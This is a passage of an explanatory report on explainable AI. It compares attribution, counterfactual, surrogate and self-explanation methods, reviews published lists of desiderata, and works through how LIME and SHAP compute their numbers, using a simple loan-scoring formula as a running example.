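# What AI explanations should do for the people who use them, and how current methods measure up

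## Kinds of AI explanation and the people who use them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for showing people why an AI system gave a particular output. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the fairly recent name to a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The need is older, and the medical program MYCIN already had a substantial explanation component in the 1970s. Researchers still don't agree on what makes an explanation good. Martens and colleagues call the problem ill-defined because the answer depends on who receives the explanation, their goal and the setting.

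### Why an output may need explaining

Many AI systems use models too large for anyone to follow. A random forest or a boosted ensemble such as XGBoost combines the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds, and a neural network can perform millions of multiplications for a single prediction, as Christoph Molnar notes in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*. Such a model is called a "black box" because the engineers who built it can print every number in it and still be unable to say why it turned down one customer and accepted another.

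Even an accurate model needs explaining, since it can be accurate for a bad reason. In another chapter, *Goals of Interpretability*, Molnar recalls an image classifier that relied on snow in the background to tell wolves from dogs, and a hospital model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The asthma pattern was in the data because doctors had treated those patients earlier and more aggressively, so fewer of them became severely ill. The model had no information about the treatment. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could wait would have made the asthma patients wait. The researchers noticed the problem only because they had built a model they could interpret.

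Catching such errors is one purpose of explanations. Martens and colleagues identify at least five: getting people to accept a system, justifying single decisions, exposing faulty reasoning in time to correct it, improving the model, and helping everyone involved learn over time. These purposes can conflict. A convincing explanation may raise acceptance but also lead a doctor to follow bad advice, one of the harms the paper warns about.

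Martens and colleagues distinguish between why the system denied someone credit and why that person is not creditworthy. The answers can differ because a model may predict well from proxies that don't cause the outcome it predicts. The methods described below address, at best, the first question, but people who receive an explanation often expect an answer to the second.

### A loan model

Suppose a bank scores applications with this formula:

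score = income in thousands of euros + 5 × years employed − 10 × open loans

The bank approves a loan at 60 points or more. An applicant with an income of €40,000, two years of employment and one open loan gets 40 + 10 − 10 = 40 points, so the bank refuses the loan. The average applicant has an income of €50,000, six years of employment and one open loan, and scores 50 + 30 − 10 = 70.

This is an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to read directly and check by hand. In a real example from March 2026, the German credit bureau SCHUFA replaced its previous basic score with one that consumers can calculate themselves (Fiedler, 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). According to SCHUFA, each of twelve criteria contributes points, the points add up to a total between 100 and 999, and consumers now see the same score as banks.

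Some people are dissatisfied even though they can add up the points. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) collected complaints from advice centres between March and May. In its *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), people report that their ratings fell although their finances hadn't changed, and that they received general replies to specific questions. One man with more than €300,000 at hand and no debts had 695 points. Another consumer asked what a flat had to do with finances. The advice centres selected striking cases, so the complaints don't show how common these problems are. But they suggest that people want to know why a criterion counts at all, which a table of points doesn't explain. In September, ntv's *Bericht* (2026) carried a report that SCHUFA also works with scores that consumers can't see.

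### Local and global, post-hoc and interpretable

A local explanation concerns one decision, for example "Two years of employment brought this applicant ten points." A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general, for example "Every year of employment brings five points." *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) argues that the difference matters in law, because a refused applicant wants the reasons in one case, while a question about a product's safety calls for an account of the whole model. The same person can need both kinds at different times. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports that people tend to want to know how a system works while they are learning it, and why it did what it did in a particular case once they are using it.

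The other division concerns where the explanation comes from. With an interpretable model, people read the explanation directly from the model. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a finished model, usually because people can't interpret the model directly. Some of these procedures are model-agnostic, using only the model's inputs and outputs. Others are model-specific and use the internals, such as a neural network's gradients. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) treats all these divisions as independent, so a post-hoc method may be local or global, and model-agnostic or model-specific. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) classifies most current techniques for large language models as post-hoc.

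A post-hoc method is separate from the model it explains, so it can be wrong about the model, and explaining a black box this way means accepting that risk. The distinction between interpretable models and post-hoc methods is not always clear, though. A regression with hundreds of terms counts as an interpretable model, but it is too large to understand as a whole. Molnar would call only very short decision trees and very sparse linear models "entirely interpretable," if he used the term at all.

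### What each method would tell the applicant

Now suppose the bank uses a black box that produces the same scores as the formula, so the applicant cannot see how the score was calculated. The bank attaches an explanation to its refusal, and what the applicant learns depends heavily on the kind of explanation.

**Feature attribution** gives each input a number for its contribution to the output compared with a baseline, usually the average case. For a linear formula with that baseline, the contribution is the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

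- Income: 40 − 50 = −10
- Years employed: 5 × 2 − 5 × 6 = −20
- Open loans: −10 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 0

The three numbers sum to −30, the difference between the applicant's score of 40 and the average of 70. Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* derives this result and uses an idea from game theory to extend it to any kind of model. The widely used method SHAP applies this idea. LIME, an alternative, calculates its numbers by fitting a small linear model around the single case. For images, methods such as Grad-CAM produce a heat map of the regions that mattered.

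The zero for open loans is easy to misread. The loan lowers this applicant's score from 50 to 40, but it gets a zero because the average applicant has one too. The explanation depends on the comparison group. Compared with young applicants who average €35,000, two years of employment and no loan, and so score 45, the same person gets +5 for income, 0 for years and −10 for the loan. Short employment is no longer a reason for the low score, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Both sets of numbers are right, but an applicant who sees only one of them, with no mention of the comparison group, can't know that the explanation depends on it.

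**A counterfactual explanation** states which change in the input would have changed the output. With an income of €60,000, the applicant would have scored 60 + 10 − 10 = 60, and the bank would have approved the application. Six years of employment would also have been enough. Closing the loan would not, unless income also rose to €50,000. Several counterfactuals can therefore be true, and a person or a search procedure chooses among them. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that names income, job tenure and loan size but withholds the fact that a different gender would also have changed the decision. Fresz and colleagues present counterfactuals as a way to inform people without disclosing in detail how the model works. This has obvious appeal for lenders, though naming the income needed does reveal a threshold. Recourse is the set of changes that are feasible for a particular applicant,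 which may or may not include earning 50% more.

**Example-based explanations** point to cases from the training data that resemble the current case or influenced the result. The applicant might learn that earlier customers with similar incomes and similarly short employment had failed to repay. This is easy to understand, but the applicant could object to being judged by what other people did.

**A surrogate explanation** replaces the black box with a simple model fitted to its outputs. For example, the model might be a rule that refuses anyone with an income under €50,000 and less than four years of employment. This rule gives the right answer for this applicant, but it would wrongly refuse somebody with an income of €45,000, three years of employment and no open loan, who scores 60 and is approved.

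**Concept-based explanations** explain a model's output using ideas that people recognise, rather than raw inputs. They are best suited to images, where the concept may be a pattern such as stripes or dots. The method would add little to the loan formula, because its three inputs are already readable. If a neural network processed the applicant's bank statements, "irregular income" could be a useful concept.

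**A self-explanation** is a language model's account, in words, of its own answer. If the bank had used a language model to assess the application, the applicant might have read that a short work history raises doubts about employment stability. This would probably be the most pleasant of the explanations to read, but it might name a reason that played no part in the decision. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework that covers all these families, stresses that fluent wording alone does not establish that an explanation is faithful to the model.

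### Who is asking

The user of an explanation is the person who receives it and works with it. The affected person is the person the system makes a decision about. In the loan case, the applicant is the affected person and the loan officer is the obvious user, but the bank's developers and auditors also need explanations. Each of them may want to know something different about the same refusal.

| Audience | Question about the refused application | Material that would help |
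|---|---|---|
| Affected person: the applicant | Why did the bank refuse me, and what would have changed its answer? | A counterfactual; the sum of points |
| Professional who decides: the loan officer | Should I follow this score or overrule it? | A local attribution, set beside what the officer knows of the customer |
| Developer | Is the weight on years employed sensible, or is there a fault in the data? | Global patterns; access to the model's internals |
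| Auditor | Does the bank treat comparable applicants alike, and can it show how it decided? | Global patterns; a stored record of each decision |

If the applicant had worked for ten years and then changed jobs, but the form counted only the new job, an attentive loan officer would spot the mistake from the −20 for years employed. A developer would want to know how many other forms had the same error. The applicant may wrongly conclude from the −20 that only waiting would help, when a higher income would be enough.

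*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argues for always naming the audience of an explanation. It distinguishes six roles, splitting the lender's staff into those who operate the system and those who set the rules for decisions, and adding the past customers whose data was used in training. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) uses four roles, close to those in the table. It assigns counterfactuals to professionals, auditors and affected people, and attributions and surrogates chiefly to developers and auditors. This assignment is a reasonable starting point, but it is a design proposal illustrated with an imagined case and still needs to be tested with the people concerned.

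These needs compete within one organisation. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a payment-fraud model with 250 trees and 87 input features that handles about 4.2 million transactions a day. Compliance officers there need tamper-evident records that let them reconstruct any single blocked payment. Analysts need short explanations that help them overrule the model quickly and correctly, while technical staff look for drift and clusters of false alarms. Interests can also conflict directly. Tomsett and colleagues mention the lender's worry that an applicant who understands the score well will game it.

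The list of audiences should not be treated as a list of job titles, because one person may hold several roles. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) objects that most schemes acknowledge this but still present roles as fixed. Roles can also be hard to assign. When a system recommends a treatment, Tomsett and colleagues call it debatable who makes the decision, and they list both the patient and the medical professionals.

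### Situated use

An explanation is in situated use when somebody relies on it for a real task, with whatever knowledge, time, authority and responsibility they have. A loan officer, for example, might have ten minutes with a customer at the desk and a manager who will ask about every overruled score. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) argues that explanation is an interaction, not a property of statements, and that it depends on what the user needs and already knows.

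The usual alternative is a benchmark. A researcher computes attributions for thousands of stored applications, replaces the inputs that received the highest attributions, and measures how far the scores move. Such a test costs little to run, is repeatable, and can show whether the attributions reflect how the model behaves. But because nobody reads the explanations, it can't show whether a loan officer would notice the missing ten years of work. Zhong follows an established division between tests that use a formal measure, tests with people, and tests in the actual application.

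*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani et al., 2025) describes engineers who give decision-makers a ranked list of influential variables and believe that this is a transparent rationale. The decision-makers then ask why one variable outranks another, what would happen if they made a change that is really open to them, and whether the data are sound in all conditions. They can't learn any of this from the ranking.

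Some researchers now use language models in place of human users. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), language models rated explanations while playing different roles. The "end user" generally gave lower ratings than the "developer" and "data scientist". The role accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in ratings of simplicity, but only 7 percent for faithfulness, as we would expect if audiences differ mainly in what they can follow. However, no real end users read the explanations, so these results only describe how models play the roles.

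Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract suggesting an evaluation with people, and 128 of those had carried one out, or 0.7 percent of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the search missed any study whose abstract used other words. An earlier survey that Suh and colleagues cite, of 300 papers from leading conferences, found user tests in one out of five. By either count, most methods are published without being tested on their intended users. Even tests with people can be far from actual use. Many of the 128 papers had recruited college students, even for tools meant for pilots, doctors or security experts, and many asked little more than whether the participants found the method explainable, yes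 or no.

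## Published lists of what an explanation should do

Anyone who tests an explanation with real users must first decide what to test for. Several groups of researchers have drawn up lists of criteria for this, often called desiderata. The lists overlap a good deal, but a word sometimes has two different meanings in them, and some lists are more useful than others to a bank choosing a method.

### Thirty-six requirements, eleven of them about usability

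Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, collected 36 requirements from papers in computer science and the social sciences. They took criteria that other researchers had proposed, added some that researchers had relied on without stating, and grouped similar ideas that went by different names. They propose that every explanation method come with a fact sheet covering all 36.

Nine of the requirements are functional and cover what a method works on, such as the type of model and data. Ten are operational and concern deployment, such as whether the explanation is a plot or text and how much its readers must already know. Eleven usability requirements cover the explanation from the reader's point of view. Four safety requirements deal with leaked information, misuse, instability and the quality of the prediction being explained. The remaining two concern how the method was validated,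 whether in user studies or in synthetic experiments.

The table applies the usability group to the applicant the loan model refused, who had an income of €40,000, two years of employment and one open loan, and scored 40 points but needed 60. The examples for actionability and chronology come from Sokol and Flach.

| Requirement | Meaning | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | The explanation is true of the model | Naming the applicant's age as a reason would be unsound, because the formula doesn't contain age |
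| Completeness | It also holds for similar cases | "Six years of employment would be enough" is true for this applicant, but not for someone with one loan and an income of €30,000, who would score 50 |
| Contextfullness | It comes with the conditions under which it holds | "Six years are enough if you earn at least €40,000 and have at most one loan" |
| Interactiveness | The reader can steer it | The applicant asks about closing the loan and learns that the score would rise only to 50 |
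| Actionability | It names something the reader can change | The number of open loans is a better reason to give than age |
| Chronology | It prefers recent events as reasons | Repaying any one of three loans would be enough, but the latest loan seems the most natural reason for the refusal |
| Coherence | It fits what the reader already believes | Few applicants would accept that more debt raises the score |
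| Novelty | It tells the reader something new | "Banks prefer higher incomes" is news to nobody |
| Complexity | It suits the reader's skills | The applicant sees points, the bank's analyst sees weights |
| Personalisation | It takes account of what this reader knows | Someone whom the bank has refused before doesn't need the scoring system explained again |
| Parsimony | It gives few reasons | The letter mentions the short employment and leaves out inputs that made no difference |

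Sokol and Flach consider personalisation the hardest of these to achieve, and three others depend on it, because whether an explanation is coherent, new or suitably complex depends on what the particular reader knows. A bank, for example, records its applicants' incomes and debts, but usually not what they believe about credit scoring.

### Twelve properties, and five more for the process

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) studied how researchers evaluate explanations in practice. They searched the titles of papers from twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020, found 606, and kept 361, of which 312 introduced a new method. They drew their list of twelve properties from conceptual work on the quality of explanations, not from a count of what these papers measured, and then used it to classify the papers' tests.

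Six of the properties concern content. Correctness means "nothing but the truth" about the model, and completeness means "the whole truth". Consistency requires identical explanations for identical inputs, and continuity requires similar explanations for similar inputs. Contrastivity is the ability to answer "why not?" and "what if?" questions. Covariate complexity concerns whether people can understand the features in the explanation.

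Three properties concern presentation. Compactness is the explanation's size, composition is its format, and confidence is a statement of how certain the prediction or the explanation is. The last three properties concern the user. Context is how relevant the explanation is to the user's needs, coherence is how well it agrees with prior knowledge, and controllability is how much the user can influence it.

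A third of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. Another 58 percent measured something, but most of those papers covered only one or two of the twelve properties on this list, and 73 covered exactly one, often coherence. Fewer than a quarter of the papers with a user study involved domain experts.

Fresz and colleagues chose this list for their study of European law because it was the most comprehensive they found and its properties were specific enough to express legal requirements. But the twelve properties mostly describe methods, and the law also cares about what an organisation does with them. So they added five properties of the process:

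- **Consilience:** whether to use more than one explanation method. If LIME and SHAP both point to short employment, their agreement is some evidence of correctness. If they disagree, there is no established way to settle the matter.
- **Computations:** when the explanation has to be ready. A loan officer with a customer at the desk needs it immediately, while an auditor can wait hours for a better one.
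- **Coverage:** what needs explaining, which may be one decision, the whole model or the influence of the training data.
- **Counterability:** whether people have a way to object to a decision, or to an explanation they believe is false.
- **Constancy:** whether the organisation needs to keep the explanation for later examination. In ambiguous cases it may also have to record how the person who used the explanation interpreted it.

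A bank could do well on all twelve of the original properties and still have nobody who reads an applicant's objection.

### Shorter lists from 2025

More recent work has tried to condense these lists. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,459 papers and found 362 that proposed an original way to measure the quality of explanations. They merged these measures into 41 groups and assigned each group to one or more of seven desiderata: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. They combined correctness and completeness into fidelity, arguing that an explanation misrepresents the model whether it leaves out a decisive feature or adds an irrelevant one.

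They kept only desiderata that a computer can measure without human participants, so they dropped controllability, composition and context, the last of which they consider too subjective to measure by proxy. That restriction makes sense for a review of automatic tests, but the remaining seven would be too narrow as a definition of a good explanation because they leave out what a particular reader needs. In the review, 18 of the 41 groups measure fidelity directly, but the literature has applied only two groups to explanations in natural language, which is the form that language models produce.

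Němeček, Krutský and colleagues (2025) reduced Fresz and colleagues' seventeen properties to six in *XAI Desiderata for Ethical AI*. They wanted a list short enough to help people choose an explanation method for systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues published a revised version, *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, in December 2025.

| New criterion | Properties it absorbs |
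|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Correctness, completeness, confidence |
| Robustness | Consistency, continuity |
| Intuitiveness | Covariate complexity, compactness, composition |
| Verifiability | Coherence |
| Actionability | Contrastivity, controllability |
| Scalability | Computations |

Verifiability differs from coherence. An explanation is coherent if it agrees with expert knowledge, and verifiable if an expert can use it to check whether the model agrees with that knowledge. For example, a correct explanation of the hospital model that rated asthma patients as low-risk was incoherent, because it contradicted what doctors know, but it was easily verifiable and exposed the model's error.

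Krutský and colleagues drop five of the seventeen properties, although they count four. They handle context by asking who the audience is, treat coverage as a separate distinction, and assign consilience and counterability to the system as a whole. They call constancy irrelevant because any information on a computer can be saved. That reason seems inadequate, because being able to save an explanation doesn't mean that the bank saved it or can prove nobody altered it later, which is what the compliance officers in the payment-fraud example needed.

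### The same word for different ideas

Readers who move between these lists can easily misunderstand them. Nauta's list is still in use, but *EXCODER* (2026), a study of models that classify time series, uses one of the list's terms for two separate ideas.

| Word | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The explanation holds beyond the single case (Sokol and Flach) | It covers much of the model's behaviour (Nauta and colleagues) |
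| Context | The conditions under which the explanation holds (Sokol and Flach) | Its relevance to the user's needs (Nauta and colleagues) |
| Consistency | Similar cases get similar explanations, and so does one case across different models (Sokol and Flach) | Identical inputs get identical explanations (Nauta and colleagues) |
| Coverage | The choice between explaining a decision, a model or the data (Fresz and colleagues) | Every case gets an explanation (Dembinsky and colleagues) |
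| Coherence | Agreement with prior knowledge (Nauta and colleagues) | Agreement between explanation methods (*EXCODER*) |

An explanation can be complete in one of the two senses but not the other. The applicant's three attributions account for the entire gap between the applicant's score and the average, so they do well on output-completeness, one part of Nauta and colleagues' definition. But the same numbers would be wrong for the next customer, so they don't generalise. Nauta and colleagues place generalisation under continuity instead. Their definition of completeness also includes reasoning-completeness, the extent to which an explanation describes the model's internal workings. Printing the whole formula would achieve both kinds of completeness, while a surrogate that matched every score by a different calculation would achieve only output-completeness.

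The lists also disagree in substance about consistency. Sokol and Flach want explanations of one case to be comparable across different models, because ideally an explanation reflects the phenomenon in the world and not a quirk of one model. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this, since two models can reach the same prediction for different reasons. If two banks refuse the same applicant, one because of income and the other because of short employment, correct explanations have to differ. Requiring explanations to agree makes sense when the question is why someone is a credit risk, but it would distort an explanation of why this bank refused.

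Sokol and Flach seem to have mixed up two of their own terms. They write that ordinary counterfactual explanations put completeness ahead of soundness because they always concern a single data point. By their definitions, the reverse is true. "With an income of €60,000 you would have got the loan" is sound, because the bank can run the model with the new income and see the approval. It isn't complete, because someone with the same income, one loan and no employment history would score only 50. Sokol's later teaching slides, *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, give counterfactuals a tick for soundness and a cross for completeness, which fits the definitions.

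### Explanation, person and process

The criteria also differ in what they describe. The statement about €60,000 is true or false of the bank's model, whoever reads it. It is actionable only if the reader can earn €20,000 more. If the bank recorded the income wrongly, its procedures determine whether a clerk will correct the file.

Correctness, completeness, consistency and continuity are properties of the explanation or the method behind it, so a developer can check them without meeting an applicant. Plausibility, novelty, suitable complexity, relevance and actionability depend on both the explanation and the person receiving it, so checking them requires information about that person. Counterability, constancy, consilience and the time available are properties of the process, and an auditor would look for them in the bank's organisation.

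Some criteria are hard to sort. Anyone can count the reasons in a letter, but whether six are too many depends on the reader. Nauta and colleagues group controllability with the user, but it also requires a system or staff member that responds to what the user asks. The sorting is still useful because it shows what kind of evidence a claim needs. A developer who reports excellent correctness and continuity, for example, has not shown whether the applicant can use the explanation.

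### Criteria that conflict

No explanation can score highly on everything, because some goals conflict, such as completeness and brevity. In the payment-fraud example, a list of contributions from all 87 inputs would be too long for an analyst who must decide quickly, but a list of the top three might omit the one that reveals a fault. An interactive explanation eases this conflict because the analyst can start with three reasons and ask for more.

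When an explanation can't be both fully sound and fully complete, researchers disagree about which to give up. Sokol and Flach report that Kulesza and colleagues would keep completeness, while Eiband and colleagues think the choice depends on the application.

The goal of novelty conflicts with the goal of agreeing with the reader's prior beliefs. Sokol and Flach want explanations to contain something surprising, but they note that people tend to ignore information that contradicts their beliefs. They propose that explanations agree with the reader's beliefs as long as those beliefs are correct. This is sensible in principle, but someone must know in advance whether the model or the reader is right. In the asthma case, the surprising explanation described the model correctly, even though the doctors were right about the patients.

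Detail conflicts with privacy and security. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant three true things about the smallest changes that would have been enough:

- €20,000 more income
- four more years of employment
- no open loan, together with €10,000 more income

Anyone who guesses that the score is a simple sum can work out that four years count as much as €20,000, so one year is worth €5,000. Closing the loan replaces €10,000 of the missing €20,000, so a loan offsets €10,000. From a single refusal, that person has worked out the bank's whole formula, apart from the choice of scale.

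Adding the conditions under which an explanation holds makes the leak worse. In an example by Sokol, an applicant learns that being older than 30 would have led to approval, and that this age threshold applies to people who earn more than £25,000. The applicant may then be tempted to "round up" their income next time. Sokol and Flach suggest vaguer wording, such as "slightly more", to protect exact thresholds. But this makes the explanation less actionable, because an applicant told to earn slightly more doesn't know whether to ask for a raise or look for another job.

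### A fact sheet for LIME

As a demonstration, Sokol and Flach completed one fact sheet for the attribution method LIME. LIME generates many artificial cases, has the black box score each one, and fits a small linear model to the scores, giving more weight to cases close to the real one. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. For data in tables, the standard software first sorts numbers into ranges, such as incomes between €30,000 and €45,000, and later picks random values within each range to create cases the black box can score.

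The functional part of the sheet is the easiest to use. LIME works with any type of model but explains only single predictions. For classification, the standard LIME software needs a model that outputs probabilities, so a bank whose system returns only "approved" or "refused" could rule LIME out at this point.

LIME does poorly on usability. Its explanations don't generalise beyond the case, so they fail on completeness, and contextfullness doesn't apply. They are static pictures that show how important a factor was but not how much changing it would achieve, so they can't guide the applicant precisely. LIME doesn't account for chronology, coherence or novelty, it can't personalise its explanations, and users can adjust complexity only indirectly. For soundness, Sokol and Flach list errors to measure in three places, which are near the case, near the closest point where the decision would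 flip, and across the whole data set. The sheet gives no values for these errors, which would differ between models anyway. Of the eleven requirements, LIME fairly clearly meets only parsimony, because it can select a few features.

The safety part warns that LIME may give different explanations for the same case, since both the artificial cases and the values within each range are random. One suggested remedy, fixing the random seed, makes two runs agree but doesn't show that the chosen run is right. According to the sheet, nobody had studied the consistency of LIME's explanations, although the main paper cites studies that had found them unstable. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* has since measured how closely LIME and SHAP each repeat their explanations of the same case.

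The entry on leaks is doubtful too. Sokol and Flach argue that LIME reveals nothing about the black box because it shows only the coefficients of its own small model, though they allow that the ranges may reveal something about the data. But if LIME were applied to the loan formula without sorting the inputs into ranges, those coefficients would come very close to the bank's own weights of 1, 5 and −10.

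The sheet lists three user studies and three simulated experiments as validation. In the user studies, people chose the better of two classifiers, improved a model by changing its features, and identified irregular behaviour. These are mostly developers' tasks. From the sheet, a bank could reasonably conclude that LIME may help its technical staff look for faults, but the bank shouldn't send LIME's output to refused applicants as advice.

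### Whether long checklists help

Sokol and Flach announced a website with fact sheets for popular methods, to which other researchers could contribute, and planned a sheet on counterfactuals next. Sokol's later slides still show a fact sheet only for LIME. By contrast, Fresz, Krutský and the *EXCODER* study all adopted Nauta's list of criteria, so researchers seem more willing to use a list of properties than to fill in a fact sheet's 36 entries for each method.

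One likely reason is that a long checklist doesn't show which items matter. Sokol and Flach reply that people can use as much of the list as they want, and that they chose the name "fact sheet" over "standard" to make this clear. They think importance depends on the application, so a fixed ranking would be wrong. They also point to surgery, where checklists keep experienced staff from simple mistakes such as leaving an instrument inside a patient.

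The surgical comparison is weaker than it looks because many of the 36 requirements have no single answer and some conflict, whereas counting instruments has a definite answer and doesn't interfere with the other items on the list. The flexibility argument is better, but it leaves the hardest decision to the user, and a company that fills in its own sheet can emphasise whatever its method does well. Sokol partly addresses this by asking users to justify their choices between competing properties.

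The 2025 lists offer more guidance. Dembinsky and colleagues put fidelity first, then consistency and continuity, then parsimony and plausibility, and treat coverage and efficiency as a bonus. They consider an exact ranking implausible and accept that the order may change with how the explanation is used. They also show why no single criterion is enough. A heat map that highlights an entire image leaves out no relevant region, and a method that names the same concept for every image is perfectly consistent, but neither reveals much about the model.

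Krutský and colleagues always require explanations to be faithful, but let the other priorities depend on the application and the audience. In their example, a school considers software that monitors students for signs of cheating. The explanations should be intuitive because the software is a form of surveillance, and robust and verifiable because the school wants to compare the software's decisions with its own experience.

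For a loan, the same scheme prioritizes verifiability and actionability, plus an intuitive explanation for an applicant who wants a different decision. This is a more useful starting point than 36 equal entries. But the links come from the researchers' own reasoning about each type of use, and the loan case gives a reason to doubt them, because robustness isn't among the applicant's priorities. If the bank used LIME without controlling its randomness, an applicant who asked twice could get two different reasons for one refusal, with no way to know which to act on.

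## Correctness to the model

An explanation is correct if it is true to the model. Correctness is separate from the model's accuracy and from the explanation's plausibility, which is its agreement with what a knowledgeable person would count as a reason. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives an example. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as reasons. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. So an explanation that names "Posting" can be correct about an accurate model even though it sounds absurd, and replacing "Posting" with "God" would make the explanation plausible but false.

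People can't tell whether an explanation is correct to the model just by looking at it. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a strange heat map may come from a faulty model or a faulty explanation, and that a sensible one may come from faults in both that hide each other. There is usually no correct explanation to compare against, because writing one would require knowing how the model reasons internally. Many people don't check correctness. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 44 percent had compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, and 23.5 percent had not evaluated correctness or had assumed it.

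### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps get their numbers

Suppose a second bank uses a risk score. An earlier default adds 40 points. High debt and irregular income together add 60 points, but either one alone adds nothing. An applicant with all three factors scores 100, and an applicant with none scores 0.

LIME fits a linear model to the black box's scores for artificial cases. It creates these cases by switching off components of the real case at random. To explain the 100 points, the components are the three warning signs; in a text, they would be words. Each artificial case z gets the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), which falls with its distance D from the real case x. LIME then chooses the linear model g, with a limited number of components, that minimizes the weighted error Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]², where f is the black box.

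The width σ determines what counts as "near". If σ is so small that only the cases with one component switched off carry weight, the coefficients are 60 for debt, 60 for irregular income and 40 for the default. If all eight combinations count equally, they are 30, 30 and 40. Changing σ alone can therefore make the default the strongest reason instead of the weakest. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They also noted that some components can't capture certain kinds of behaviour. For example, switching patches of an image on and off won't reveal why a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro".

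SHAP starts from a different idea. It reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much the output changes when each input appears, and averages the change over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write the contribution of input i as

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

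In the risk score, high debt adds 60 points relative to an applicant with no warning signs if irregular income is already known, and nothing otherwise. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so debt gets 30 points. Irregular income also gets 30, and the default gets 40. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up contributions in this way, only these values meet three conditions. The contributions must sum to the output, a missing input must get zero, and an input's contribution must not shrink when the model changes to depend on it more. They also showed that LIME's regression produces SHAP values if specific other weights replace its distance weights, and they call this method Kernel SHAP.

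Saliency maps are the usual counterpart for images. The simplest ones colour each pixel by the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the patterns found by a late layer of the network, so it highlights regions instead of single pixels. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, then multiplies the result by the difference between the two images at each pixel. A pixel that is identical in both images therefore gets zero. The reference is often all black, in which case a black patch always gets zero, even if the model relies on it.

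### When one of two identical inputs does nothing

The definition of SHAP does not specify what it means for an input to be unknown. Suppose a model's output is A, and a second input, B, always equals A in the data. Each input is 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5. For a case with A = B = 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so SHAP has to divide the difference of 0.5 between A and B.

| Known inputs | Expected output, marginal version | Expected output, conditional version |
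|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only A | 1 | 1 |
| Only B | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The marginal version fills in unknown inputs with values drawn from the data, regardless of the known inputs. Learning B then changes nothing, so SHAP gives A 0.5 and B 0. The conditional version uses only values that fit the known inputs. If B is 1, A must be 1 too, so whichever input comes first gets 0.5 and the other gets 0. Averaged over both orders, each gets 0.25.

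Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use essentially this case to argue for the marginal version. They distinguish a property of the person from the value someone enters into the program. Changing the entry for B does not change the output, however closely A and B are correlated in the world. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but they approximated these by assuming independent inputs, which gives the marginal version. Janzing and colleagues therefore warned other researchers against "improving" the approximation.

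The conditional answer is still useful for a different question. If the bank removed a protected attribute B from its model but kept a close proxy A, an auditor may want the explanation to include B. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as a debate about indirect influence and finds difficulties with both versions. The conditional version requires an additional model of how the inputs depend on each other, while the marginal version runs the black box on combinations that never occur, such as A = 1 and B = 0.

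*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) offers a third answer. It distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant", one of which is that an input adds no information beyond the others. By that standard neither A nor B matters, since either can replace the other. Correctness in this report concerns what the model does, so 0.5 and 0 is the correct answer. But someone who reads the 0 as "B has nothing to do with the outcome" will draw a false conclusion.

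### Unstable explanations

Explanations of the same case can vary for several reasons, only some of which count against correctness. Ribeiro and colleagues thought LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise", but its results can vary between runs, as noted in the fact sheet. Kernel SHAP's results can too. When two runs on the same fixed model differ, at least one must be wrong. Using more samples reduces this problem but takes more computing time.

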